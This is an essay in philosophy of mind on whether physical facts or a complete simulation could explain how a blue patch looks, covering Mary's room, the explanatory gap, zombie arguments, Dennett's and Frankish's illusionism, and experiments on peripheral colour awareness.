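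The natural response is that the distances among the pebbles are artificial and that only real relations count. The similarity a person notices between two colours is one candidate, but "looks more like" is already a relation between looks, so an account that relied on it would not explain looks in other terms. Causal relations are a better candidate for anyone who wants the simulation to explain colour experience, since the pebbles do not affect one another in any way that matches the ratings.

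GPT-4's ratings have causes, so causes of some kind are not enough either. The proposal's supporters have to require more of the causal relations found in people, such as those that produce afterimages, draw attention to a bright patch or make a colour seem warm. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a commentary on Palmer, argues that the nature of colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as inside it. A complete simulation would include those relations, which a table of ratings leaves out. Including them makes the proposal more plausible but turns it into functionalism, because a colour quality is then its whole role in the person's mental life rather than its place among the colours.

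### What a unique place would settle

Given a table of the distances between 93 cities with the names removed, someone with an atlas could work out which row was Paris, because no other city has the same set of distances. Someone without an atlas could learn that one row is near several others and far from the rest, but not what any of the cities is like. Kawakita and colleagues' program can match one unnamed table to another, but like Horst's Martian it has nothing that links the rows to how colours look.

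Moritz Schlick, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, held that people can communicate the form of experience but not its content, and Kleiner builds on this remark. If Schlick was right, even a perfect table of the relations among colours would leave the content out. Bernard Harrison thinks the distinction between form and content breaks down. In *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint* (1999), he argues that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with all the same relations, so two such sets are not possible. The second set is certainly hard to describe, but that is no reason to think it impossible. A person blind from birth could not say what colours are like either, and that is no reason to think that colours don't exist.

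Even so, if each colour has a unique place, so that no rearrangement of human colours preserves the relations among them, then Locke's man cannot have simply exchanged blue and yellow, with the other colours adjusted to fit. If violets still look different to him, only three possibilities remain. The relations among his colours may differ from other people's, in which case a long enough experiment could find the difference. He may be mistaken about which of his own experiences are alike. Or violets may give him a quality that nobody else has, from a whole set of alien colours with the same relations as ours.

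## Testing whether the physical facts imply the experience

A complete simulation contains far more than the similarities among colours, including every cell and connection and every cause of the person's words, memories and moods. Even if nobody can tell how blue looks from a table of similarities, someone might be able to tell from all the physical facts. Philosophers have tested this by comparing colour experience with ordinary cases in which facts about large things follow from facts about small ones.

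### What "follows" means

Water molecules attract one another strongly enough to stay close together, but not so strongly that they can't slide past one another. So water keeps its volume and takes the shape of its glass. Anyone who knows these facts and what "liquid" means can work out that water is a liquid, without needing an extra law to connect such molecules with liquidity.

The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson disagree about experience but agree that this is the right standard for a reduction. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), they argue that someone who has the concept of water could in principle work out the truths about water from the lower-level facts by reasoning alone. A list of particles doesn't rule out angels, so the reasoner must also know that the list is complete. The list doesn't show which planet is ours, so the reasoner must also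 know their own location. And because some truths about ordinary things depend on how those things look or feel to people, Chalmers and Jackson add the facts about experience. They leave open whether the facts about experience follow from the physical ones, which is what we want to know about the blue patch.

The reasoner doesn't need a definition of what they are trying to explain. Suppose Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most people agree that Smith doesn't *know* it. They can work this out even though philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge. So the lack of a definition of "looks blue" is no reason to dismiss the test for colour.

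Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued that even truths about water don't follow from microphysics by reasoning alone, and the philosopher Polger also treats water as a counterexample to this standard. If they are right, failing to deduce how blue looks wouldn't by itself show that the experience is nonphysical, since nobody thinks water is nonphysical. Jackson answers that the deduction about water fails only when we leave out some of the physical facts. "H₂O covers most of the planet" doesn't imply that water does. But if we add that H₂O is the clear, nearly tasteless liquid that fills the lakes and that people call "water", the conclusion follows. This seems right about water, so the question about colour is what we could add to the simulation that would let us deduce how blue looks.

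### The archangel and the scientist

The philosopher C. D. Broad, in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could perceive atoms. If chemistry is purely mechanical, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, and predict its effects on the lining and nerves of a human nose. But he could not predict that ammonia would smell as it does, or smell at all, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Broad concluded that smells and colours depend on matter through laws that nobody could deduce from anything simpler.

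Broad also thought it possible that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. Quantum mechanics has since explained much of chemistry, which raises the question of whether smells will be explained too. Broad anticipated this question, arguing that his archangel could not predict the smell even if chemistry were entirely mechanical.

A physicalist can reply that the archangel *would* know the smell, and the discussion then stalls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson's version avoids this because his character seems to find something out. Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including how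 light from the sky leads people to say "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room. The argument applies to the person looking at the patch as follows.

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about the person.
2. When she leaves and sees something blue, she learns something about what the person's experience was like.
3. So there is a fact about the person that is not a physical fact.

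In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) claims that Mary did not know in her room how blue looks, even if she could have imagined it. Better logic would not have helped, since she won't say on leaving that she could have worked it out. What she learns concerns other people. Everyone agrees that her own first experience of blue is new, and there were no facts about it to know before it happened. But other people had been having such experiences all along, and the trouble for physicalism is that Mary realises she had missed something about them.

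Mary has a partial real-life counterpart in Knut Nordby, whom Chalmers mentions in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003). Nordby was a Norwegian scientist who worked on the physiology of colour vision although he lacked the cones for it. His case is good evidence that someone can know a lot of this science without seeing colours, but Mary is supposed to know all of it.

The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute dualism too, because Mary would still learn something on leaving even if a dualist had lectured her about qualia on her black-and-white television. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could plausibly teach her everything in physics, but could not teach her everything about qualia. The reply is a good one, but it assumes that every physical fact can be learned from a lecture. A physicalist could deny this, and so reject the claim that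 Mary knew all the physical facts.

### What Mary gains

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine blue. Someone who has read everything about bicycles may still be unable to ride one, but this doesn't show that there are nonphysical facts about bicycles.

Jackson replied by supposing that Mary once heard a lecture in her room about whether anyone can know what goes on in other minds. After seeing her first tomato, she thinks she knows what other people experience when they see one. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so she must be worrying about something else, presumably whether she has learned a fact about other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Mary can now reason, "if seeing red is like this, then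 it is not like that", and that an ability can't be the "if" part of a conditional.

These are good reasons to think that Mary gains more than abilities, though Jackson admitted he had no proof. A complete simulation would also narrow her worry. She could scan her own brain and check whether it responds to the tomato as the other person's does. If it does, the only question left for her would be whether the tomato looks the same to two people in the same brain state, and a physicalist will say it must.

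Earl Conee proposed instead that Mary becomes acquainted with the look of blue, as a traveller becomes acquainted with a city by visiting it. But acquaintance is hard to define. If it just means having the experience, the proposal adds nothing, because everyone already agreed that Mary has a new experience. If it is a kind of knowledge, we still have to ask whether it includes knowledge of a fact.

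Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He imagined someone trying to trick her with a blue banana as she leaves the room. Mary could scan her own brain, see that it is in the same state as other people's brains when they see blue, and recognise the trick. Dennett thought that we expect her to learn something because we underestimate what knowing *every* physical fact would involve.

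Dennett's warning is reasonable, because nobody can picture knowing what every neuron in a brain does. But the banana case shows only that Mary could find the right word for her experience once she was having it. She might even manage this without the scanner. If each colour has a unique pattern of similarities to the others, she could look at a large set of unlabelled discs, judge how similar they are and match them to the published map. Both methods require her to see colours first, but Jackson asked whether she could know how blue looks before seeing any. Dennett needs to show that complete physical knowledge would tell her this too, and the banana case does not establish that.

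### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s and became a physicalist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now denies that Mary learns any new truth on leaving the room. He has adopted representationalism, and thinks we expect her to learn one because we have the wrong picture of experience. Someone who insists that Mary learns that "seeing blue is like *this*" takes "this" to refer to a feature of her experience, but representationalists hold that no such feature exists beyond what the experience represents. Jackson concluded that Lewis and Nemirow were right about what Mary gains, although he couldn't see how anyone could have known it without representationalism.

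According to the encyclopedia, it is unclear why representationalism should lead Jackson to say that Mary gains only abilities, since he could have said that she makes no progress at all. The blue paint case raises a more serious problem, because someone might know exactly what an experience represents and still not know how blue looks. Torin Alter thinks the knowledge argument may be just as strong when restated in representationalist terms. So Jackson's reasons for rejecting the argument are only as good as his case for representationalism, including its claim that representing blue in the right way is all there is to seeing it.

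### The explanatory gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, drew a more modest conclusion about what we can explain. Saul Kripke had argued that pain can't be identical with the firing of certain nerve fibres, but Levine thought this argument revealed only a gap in our understanding. Heat has no such gap, because physics explains how moving molecules do everything we expect of heat, such as expanding mercury. The firing of nerve fibres can similarly explain why pain makes people pull their hands away, but not why it feels as it does.

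Levine applied the same reasoning to colour. For the blue patch, the argument is as follows.

1. To explain how the patch looks, an account must make it intelligible why the person's brain state goes with that look and not another.
2. Everything in the simulation's account of that state would seem to fit the look of green just as well.
3. So the simulation leaves the look of the patch unexplained.

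Levine's conclusion is weaker than Jackson's. He says it does not imply that materialism is false. The brain state might *be* the experience of blue even though nobody can see why, just as a person may know two facts about the same woman without realising that they concern one woman. We need a further premise to get from a gap in our understanding to a claim about what exists. Chalmers adds the premise that what physics cannot explain is not physical.

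Some facts are brute, meaning that they have no explanation. Levine's example is the strength of gravity, which, as far as he knew, no basic law explained. Someone could say that the link between a brain state and the look of blue is also a brute fact. Levine replied that we expect brute facts in basic physics, but experience seems to arise only in highly organised systems, and a materialist should be able to explain what happens in those in terms of lower-level processes. This is a reasonable expectation for a materialist, but Levine admitted that he had no general theory of when a demand for explanation is appropriate.

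Imagine a creature that acts just as we do around blue things but has hydraulic valves where we have neurons. The experience of blue might be the firing of certain cells, or it might be either the firing of those cells or the opening of certain valves. Every human fits both hypotheses. If we understood why the firing of those cells comes with the look of blue, we could check whether the valves have the same feature. Because we don't, we can't tell which hypothesis is true, and the same difficulty will arise for a computer.

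The philosopher David Papineau objects to the usual question of how brain processes "give rise to" experience, because it assumes that there are two things. Fire gives rise to smoke, but H₂O doesn't give rise to water, because it *is* water. This is a good point about wording, and anyone who thinks the experience is identical with the brain state should stop asking how one produces the other. But Levine's question doesn't need the phrase. We can ask what in the description of the neurons would allow someone to recognise the state as an experience of blue. For water, the answer to the equivalent question is that H₂O fills the lakes, freezes in winter and so on.

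Another reply is that people once thought life was beyond physical explanation, and biology proved them wrong. Chalmers answers that these people, the vitalists, doubted that mechanisms could account for what organisms *do*, such as grow and reproduce, and that once biologists had explained this, there was nothing left to explain. Broad also doubted that mechanisms could explain life, but he thought that being alive was simply a matter of behaving in certain ways. He did not think the same about smells and colours. So the history of biology is a good reason to expect a physical explanation of everything the person does when looking at the patch, but it doesn't show whether the look of the patch is one of those things.

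According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine increasingly questions in his later work whether physicalism can meet the demand for explanation, and has moved towards the view that experience emerges from matter without following from it. Broad held a similar view.

### From conceivable to possible

The remaining test tries to use possibility to draw conclusions about the world from our understanding. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers held that almost everything follows from the physical facts, but that experience does not. He argued for this with zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experience. For the person looking at the patch, the argument is as follows.

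1. We can conceive of a world with all the same physical facts in which the patch does not look blue to this person.
2. If such a world is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts do not fix how the patch looks, and physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The argument doesn't need a case as extreme as zombies. Chalmers points out in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that a duplicate who briefly saw a slightly different shade at one spot in the background would be enough. This duplicate is a living body with the same atoms in the same arrangement, not a simulation, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a computer could see blue.

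The step from "conceivable" to "possible" is the most disputed, partly because it fails in some cases. Someone may find it conceivable that 8,633 is a prime number, although it is 89 times 97 and so cannot be prime. Chalmers therefore counts something as conceivable only if unlimited careful reasoning would never reveal a contradiction in it, which excludes this example because dividing 8,633 by 89 would reveal one.

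Water is a harder case. Pure reasoning could not have shown that water is H₂O, so in Chalmers's sense it is conceivable that it isn't. Yet Kripke argued that if water is H₂O, there is no possible world in which it is something else. Chalmers replies that people who conceive of water as something else are imagining a world in which another substance, XYZ, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. On his view, that world is possible, but they misdescribe it by calling XYZ "water".

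The zombie world might likewise be a possible world that we have wrongly described. The description could be wrong in two places, one of which is the word "experience". Something can look like water without being water, but it is hard to see how something could feel exactly like an experience of blue without being one. Chalmers concludes that the description can't be wrong about experience.

The zombie argument can also be challenged over its physical description of the world. Physicists describe what mass and charge do, such as resisting acceleration or attracting and repelling other things, but perhaps not what has these powers. The zombie world might then have the same structure as ours but different underlying properties in the roles of mass and charge. If the properties that fill those roles in our world make experience possible, a world that shared both them and the structure would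 have to contain experience. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, and is closely related to Porter's reverse monism. Chalmers accepts that his argument cannot rule it out, so he concludes that either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

### Can anyone really conceive of a zombie?

Some physicalists reject the argument at the start. They hold that "seeing blue" means being in a state with certain causes and effects, so a creature that is in a state with the same causes and effects but doesn't see blue is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Chalmers replies that people don't mean this by "seeing blue", and most philosophers agree with him on that point.

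A more cautious critic says that zombies seem conceivable only because we haven't thought hard enough, just as 8,633 can seem prime until we find that it is 89 × 97. Nobody has held all the physical facts about a brain in mind, so nobody has checked whether they contradict the absence of experience. Chalmers answers that we know these facts all concern structure and change, and that such facts could contradict the absence of experience only if our idea of experience were itself an idea of structure or function. This is a serious answer, but it will not persuade a critic who thinks our idea of experience might turn out to be functional.

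The person's zombie twin would also say "blue, a little darker than the sky", and would insist that no simulation could explain how the patch looks. Chalmers admits that this is strange but denies that it is incoherent. The twin's testimony is still a good reason to be careful with our own intuitions, because the twin would report the same ones.

A similar argument can be made against dualism. The philosopher Richard Brown pointed out that we can also conceive of a creature that is physically identical to a person, has nothing nonphysical added, and *does* have experiences. If such a creature is possible, the physical facts it shares with a person are enough for experience, and dualism is false. Brown's creature and the zombie therefore can't both be possible, however easily we seem to conceive of both. A dualist has to say that we only seem to conceive of Brown's creature, and a physicalist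 can say the same about the zombie. The zombie argument is therefore unlikely to settle the matter for anyone who is undecided. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers, 37% of the philosophers who responded thought that zombies were conceivable but impossible, 24% that they were possible and 16% that they were inconceivable.

All three tests start from the claim that how the patch looks doesn't follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone, so they are not independent evidence. Someone who comes to doubt that claim because of a reply to the Mary argument should also become less sure of the explanatory gap and zombie arguments.

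### If Mary could run the simulation

Suppose Mary has a complete simulation in her room. Jackson already allowed her every physical fact, so the simulation gives her no new ones, but she could use it to test some of the replies to his argument. She could simulate her own brain, feed it the signals her eyes would send if someone showed her a coloured patch, and have an assistant record the result without telling her. If the simulated Mary says "So that's what it looks like!", the real Mary will say so too, which counts against Dennett's claim that she would not be surprised. If the simulated Mary shrugs, that counts against Jackson, who supports his claim that she learns something by saying that she won't greet the colour with "ho, hum".

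Mary seems more likely than not to exclaim in surprise when she first sees colour, but this wouldn't prove Jackson right. With the simulation, we could trace her exclamation to patterns of firing that had never occurred in her brain before. A zombie Mary would say the same thing for the same reasons. So a physicalist can explain the exclamation without a nonphysical fact, and perhaps also why the rest of us are so sure she would make it.

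Mary could also use the simulation to find which cells fire when a person sees blue, then stimulate the matching cells in her own visual cortex. She would see blue without leaving the room or using any blue light. Jackson described a similar case in 1982, in which a man called Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one kind of red. Jackson wrote that if surgeons copied Fred's visual system into other people, those people would say they finally knew what the extra colour was like, although they had already known every physical fact about Fred.

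Altering her cortex would therefore not help Mary meet the standard that water meets. She would have used her physical knowledge to have the experience, and learned from the experience how blue looks. Broad had already allowed that the archangel could smell the ammonia. The case is harder if she skips the experience and puts her brain directly into the state of someone who remembers seeing blue. She could then recognise and imagine blue, and most people would probably say that she knew how it looked. But she would still have changed her brain instead of inferring how blue looks from the physical facts.

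Physicalists can reply that if knowing how blue looks requires having been in a certain kind of brain state, then we should expect Mary's ignorance even in a purely physical world. They have developed this reply into a theory of the special concepts that people use for their own experiences. The reply doesn't close the gap between the physical facts and the experience, but it makes the gap weaker evidence against physicalism.

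### Which step each side gives up

If the tests succeed, they show that nobody could work out how the patch looks by reasoning from the simulation. Any conclusion about what exists depends on the further steps, and defenders of each view reject a different one.

| View | Does the look of the patch follow from the physical facts by reasoning? | Could the physical facts be the same and the look different? | What the view gives up |
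|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism, or functionalism as a matter of definition | Yes, or there is nothing further to deduce | No | That Mary learns a new fact, and that zombies are conceivable |
| Physicalism on which people discover that an experience is a brain state | No | No | The step from "conceivable" to "possible" |
| Property dualism | No | Yes | Physicalism |
| Russellian monism | Not from facts about structure alone | Only if the underlying properties differ | That physics as we now write it describes everything about matter |

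Premise 2 of the original argument says that causal relations alone do not settle the colour quality. If "settle" means "allow someone to work out", only people in the top row deny the premise. If it means "fix", physicalists in the second row deny the premise too.

The first meaning matters more for whether the simulation *explains* how blue looks. Physicalists in the second row can say that the person's brain state is the experience of blue, but they can't derive this from the simulation. They have to add it as a separate principle, and Chalmers points out that this principle plays the same role in their theory as a basic law does in a dualist's.

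## First option: denying that there is a colour quality to explain

Eliminativists deny that there are colour qualities as philosophers describe them, so they need no extra principle to link brain states with how things look. To many people this sounds like denying that the person sees blue at all, so it matters exactly what eliminativists deny.

### What Dennett kept and what he denied

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) granted that conscious experience is real and has properties. He accepted that when someone sees a patch as blue and not green, some property of an event inside them makes this true. Philosophers had described qualia as ineffable (nobody can fully describe them), intrinsic (they belong to the experience on its own, whatever the experience causes or resembles), private (nobody else can check them) and directly known to the person who has them. Dennett denied that any property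 of experience is special in these ways. On his view, the person still sees the patch, tells it from a green one and says "blue", but without any such property.

Dennett could have said that qualia are properties of the brain which philosophers have slightly misdescribed. He regarded the choice between saying this and denying that qualia exist as largely tactical. Similarly, a biologist could call DNA "élan vital", the old term for a supposed life force, but this would only mislead people. So some of the disagreement on the forum about whether Dennett denies colour was about his choice of words, but not all of it. One commenter on *Consciousness* pointed out that Dennett denies there is any "private shade of homogeneous pink", and thought the phrase fairly described what people experience.

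### Two coffee tasters

In Dennett's best-known example, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn are coffee tasters at Maxwell House, where their job is to keep the flavour the same from year to year. After about six years, neither likes the coffee any more. Chase says it tastes as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual machinery, so the coffee tastes different to him.

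Either man could be wrong. Perhaps the taste drifted too slowly for Chase to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering how the coffee used to taste, like an adult who returns to a childhood classroom and finds the desks smaller than expected. Or the taste and the standards may both have shifted a little. Suppose, to simplify, that a taster's liking for the coffee equals the strength of some pleasant quality minus the standard he expects. With made-up figures, the possibilities look like this.

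| | Quality | Standard | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years ago | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Now, if Chase's story is true | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Now, if Sanborn's story is true | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Now, if both have shifted | 5.5 | 6.5 | −1 |

Each man can be confident about the last column, because he used to like the coffee and now he doesn't. To know which row he is in, he would have to compare today's quality with the one he remembers, and his memory may have changed too. Dennett concluded that without outside tests the tasters are guessing, much as people guess whether a room has stayed at the same temperature.

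An observer can do somewhat better. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee in blind tastings a few minutes apart, we have little reason to trust his claim that its taste hasn't changed in six years. If physiologists find a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue, they have good evidence for his claim that the coffee now tastes different to him. But what the tasters say and do depends on both how the coffee tastes to them and the standards they judge it by, so behavioural tests can identify cases where only one of these has changed, but not cases where both have.

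Even complete physiological knowledge would not settle the hardest version. Suppose a surgeon swaps Chase's taste connections so that sugar tastes salty, and Chase then adapts until he passes every test as he did before. Physiologists find that he adapted through a change in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Dennett offered two accounts. On one, sugar still tastes salty to Chase, but he no longer notices because his memories have changed. On the other, the taste arises only after the comparison, so sugar tastes sweet to him again. The physiological findings fit both. Chase's own opinion can't settle the matter either, since the physiologists were called in to check it.

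### The same case with blue

Dennett also described a colour version. A neurosurgeon operates on someone overnight, and in the morning the grass looks red and the sky yellow. The surgeon might have reversed the signals in an early pathway, such as the optic nerve, or left that pathway alone and reversed the links through which the brain compares today's colours with remembered ones. In the second case, by hypothesis, the colour qualities have stayed the same and only the person's reactions have changed. The person would be equally astonished either way and couldn't tell which operation the surgeon had done.

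A researcher with a complete simulation could tell at once, so outside evidence is better than introspection here. But suppose the person then adapts fully, through changes in the comparison process. The simulation would include those changes, but the researcher would still have to decide whether the colour quality belongs before or after the comparison, and the causal facts would not determine the answer.

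Dennett concluded that there is no fact to find. Someone who believes in qualia can reply that there is a fact, but that neither the person nor the researcher can know it. Dennett's cases don't refute this reply, but it weakens the case for qualia because it gives up direct knowledge of them, which was the main reason for being so sure that they exist.

A better reply is that all these cases rely on memory, which nobody thinks is infallible. The person may not know whether blue looks as it did before the operation, yet still know that the left half of a card now looks different from the right half. Dennett considered the general form of this reply, "I know how it is with me right now", and asked what follows from such knowledge. In the card case, it follows that the halves differ. But the person can report that difference and act on it, so the simulation explains the report and the action.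 The dispute is about what, if anything, is left to explain beyond such reports and actions. Dennett made it seem that little is left, but he didn't show that nothing is.

Dennett also collected medical cases in which patients had lost some abilities but kept others that normally go with them. One patient sorted and matched colours without error but couldn't name the colours he saw, and he was unaware of any problem. Another saw only greys to the left of centre and knew it. Dennett asked philosophers which of these patients still had normal colour qualia, and some gave confident answers that contradicted one another. Their disagreement is a good reason to doubt that philosophers share a clear concept of qualia, but it is weaker evidence that qualia don't exist. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but that doesn't show that nothing is alive.

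If there are no ineffable qualities, we need another explanation of why blue is so hard to describe. Dennett compared this difficulty with an old spy trick, in which two agents identify each other by fitting together the halves of a torn Jello box. The torn edge is too irregular to describe well enough to forge, and the easiest way to specify its shape is to point to the other half. Similarly, a person's visual system responds to a complicated property of things, which the person can pick out only as the one they respond to in this way. On this account, asking whether your blue is my blue means asking whether we would tell the same things apart in the same range of conditions, and experimenters can find that out.

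### Looking for the trick

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, turned this kind of position into a research programme. He compared the available options to those of someone who sees an apparent case of psychokinesis, the power to move objects by thought. That person could revise physics, explain the power with known forces, or look for a trick. Illusionists look for the trick, holding that experiences have no qualitative properties and that people misrepresent their sensory states as having them when they introspect.

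Many physicalists hold the weaker view that colour qualities are real but people wrongly take them to be private, ineffable and intrinsic. Frankish argues that this view is unstable. Experiences of blue might share some complicated physical property that usually makes people judge that they have a blue quale, which Frankish calls a "quasi-phenomenal" property. If colour qualities are no more than this, he argues, calling them real is like calling psychokinesis real because some people can create the illusion of it. If colour qualities are something more, physicalists have to say what that is, and Frankish doubts that they can after denying that the qualities are private, ineffable and intrinsic.

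Illusionists then have to explain why the person is so sure that the patch has a special look which no physical account could capture. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. The explanation can't rely on a felt quality anywhere, even in introspection, because that is what illusionists deny. One possibility Frankish sketches is that people can recognise a type of sensory state when it recurs, without knowing what it consists of. They may also have a general idea, inborn or learned, of a simple inner property that they know directly. Together these would produce the thought "this kind of quality". Frankish compares this to a believer at a séance who talks about "that kind of ectoplasm" and has picked out something other than ectoplasm.

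This gives researchers with a complete simulation a specific task. They would look for the state that the patch causes in the person's visual system, then for the process by which the person recognises that state, and work out what information that process loses. They would then trace the effects through to the person's remark that no simulation could explain how blue looks.

### What would count as success

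Chalmers isn't an illusionist, but he thinks everyone should work on a more neutral version of this problem. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he defines the meta-problem as, roughly, the problem of explaining why we think there is a problem of consciousness. The main evidence is "problem reports", such as the remark that it is hard to see how consciousness could be physical. Such remarks are behaviour, so researchers can study them as they study other behaviour, by looking for the mechanism that produces them. Chalmers's version leaves open whether the remarks are true.

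Just producing the remarks is too easy a test, since a program trained on philosophers' writings could print them. A complete simulation would produce them through the same causes as the person does, but a long list of causes may not explain much either. An explanation would be more convincing if it predicted which states puzzle people. Many people find the look of blue mysterious, but hardly anyone is mystified by what it is like to believe that Paris is in France. The explanation should also predict how changing the mechanism would change the remarks. For example, after a particular change, the simulated person might still match and name colours perfectly but stop finding it obvious that Mary learns something when she leaves her room. If the intuition is inborn, as Frankish suspects, it should survive when researchers delete the simulated person's memories of philosophy.

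If all this worked, illusionists could argue that when we can fully explain people's belief in something, such as UFOs, by causes that have nothing to do with the thing itself, we have a reason to discount the belief. This is a serious argument against someone who thinks colour qualities are nonphysical and have no effect on what people say. It is much weaker against a physicalist who identifies the quality with one of the brain states that cause these remarks, because the quality is then among the causes of the belief.

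White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main positions can give its own account of why people report that consciousness is hard to explain, and that we can't choose between these accounts without already assuming one of the positions. That seems right if we succeed in explaining the reports. Failure would be more informative, because illusionists depend on there being such an explanation.

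In another argument aimed at physicalists, Frankish says that if a property resists physical explanation and people can detect it from only one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion. This argument requires that people can be wrong about their own experience. Some of the best evidence that they can be comes from experiments on colour at the edges of vision.

### How much colour people see

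One commenter on Porter's post stood with their nose against a wall, held a sheet of red or yellow paper out on each side, and reported that they could always tell the colours apart. Another replied that the sheets might have differed in brightness, and that the brain could have supplied the colours from memory.

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, studied more natural viewing. They gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and asked them just to explore filmed 20-second scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal. The first four scenes were ordinary. In the fifth, after seven seconds, the colour began to drain from everything outside a circle centred on wherever the person was looking. This took five seconds, and the surroundings stayed grey for the remaining eight. The circle was one of four sizes, with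 40 people tested on each. The experimenters then asked four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with a direct question about the colours. They counted people as unaware only if they answered no every time and confirmed this after seeing the effect again.

| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
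| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10° is about 20 centimetres across at arm's length and covers less than 5% of the visual field. At that size, 12 of the 40 people did not notice the change. When the experimenters showed them the effect again and told them where to attend, everyone could see the grey. In a further experiment, 20 people who were watching for a loss of colour couldn't reliably detect it beyond about 37.5°, in a display that extended to 45°.

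Zeleznikow-Johnston, Aizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Are Color Experiences the Same across the Visual Field?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared people's judgements of how similar colours were to one another in central vision with the same judgements made 60° from the centre, while controlling for eye movements, memory and expectation. When the coloured areas were large, the two sets of judgements were equivalent. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, used a computer model of human vision and also found no large difference in colourfulness between the centre and the periphery.

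These results are compatible, because Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked people about the colours, whereas Cohen and colleagues' participants were busy looking at something else. People can apparently see colour far from the centre of gaze when they attend to it, but they often fail to notice that it has gone if their attention is elsewhere.

It is less clear that Cohen and colleagues' participants were wrong about their own experience. They may have stopped experiencing the colour without noticing. They may have noticed and forgotten, although Cohen and colleagues think this unlikely. Or their brains may have filled in the missing colour, in which case they were right about how things looked and wrong only about the display. Metzger, Toscani and Valsecchi (2026) found some support for filling in: memory of an object's usual colour affects how the object looks more in the periphery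 than in the centre. But in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) found that two of the six people who had just seen part of a familiar scene noticed that its colour was missing, compared with none of the six who had seen a plain grey image. The groups were small, so the result needs repeating.

Cohen and colleagues admit that their method may be logically unable to distinguish between failures of awareness, memory and access. The imaginary coffee tasters raise the same problem. A complete simulation would show whether cells that respond to colour stayed active, but not, by itself, whether that activity was an experience.

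Even as Cohen and colleagues interpret them, the experiments concern how much colour people experience, whereas illusionists make a claim about what experiencing colour is. Frankish draws this distinction but still thinks such findings help his case, because they suggest that people can be confident and wrong about their own visual experience. That is fair, but being wrong about colour at the edge of vision is a modest error. The person in the running case is looking straight at the patch and attending to it, and nobody has shown that people are mistaken about whether such a patch looks blue.

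### Is an illusion of blue an experience of blue?

Most people's first objection to illusionism is that it is self-defeating. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but if the patch seems to the person to look blue, it does look blue to them. Searle, whom Frankish quotes, wrote that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings here. It may mean that the person has an inner experience with the felt quality of blue, in which case the objection is true but trivial, and illusionists never claimed otherwise. Or it may mean that the person represents their own state as having that quality. People can represent things that don't exist, so it doesn't follow that the quality is there. This reply shows that illusionism is consistent, but not that it is true. Frankish still has to explain how a brain state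 comes to represent a quality that nothing has, which he admits is a major challenge.

Critics answer that we don't merely represent our colour qualities but are directly acquainted with them, so we can't be wrong about them. Frankish has a strong reply. To think about a quality, remember it or mention it, a person must represent it, and that process could go wrong. So even if acquaintance itself ruled out error, the person's thoughts and words about the quality could still be mistaken. Levine, who favours acquaintance, concedes something similar in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019), saying it is unclear how acquaintance with the contents of experience can provide data for a theory of experience.

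The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. Critics say that the felt quality is what a theory has to explain, so a theory that leaves it out explains something else. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, says this begs the question, since the dispute is about whether the quality is real. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness* (2019), he asks what could justify continued confidence in the quality once we have explained away all our intuitions about it. His opponent in the exchange *Phenomenal Consciousness* replies that qualities are how the world appears to us, and that they exist even though nobody yet understands how they follow from brain processes. A neutral judge could reasonably treat the look of the patch as a better-supported starting point than any current theory of introspection, though still open to revision.

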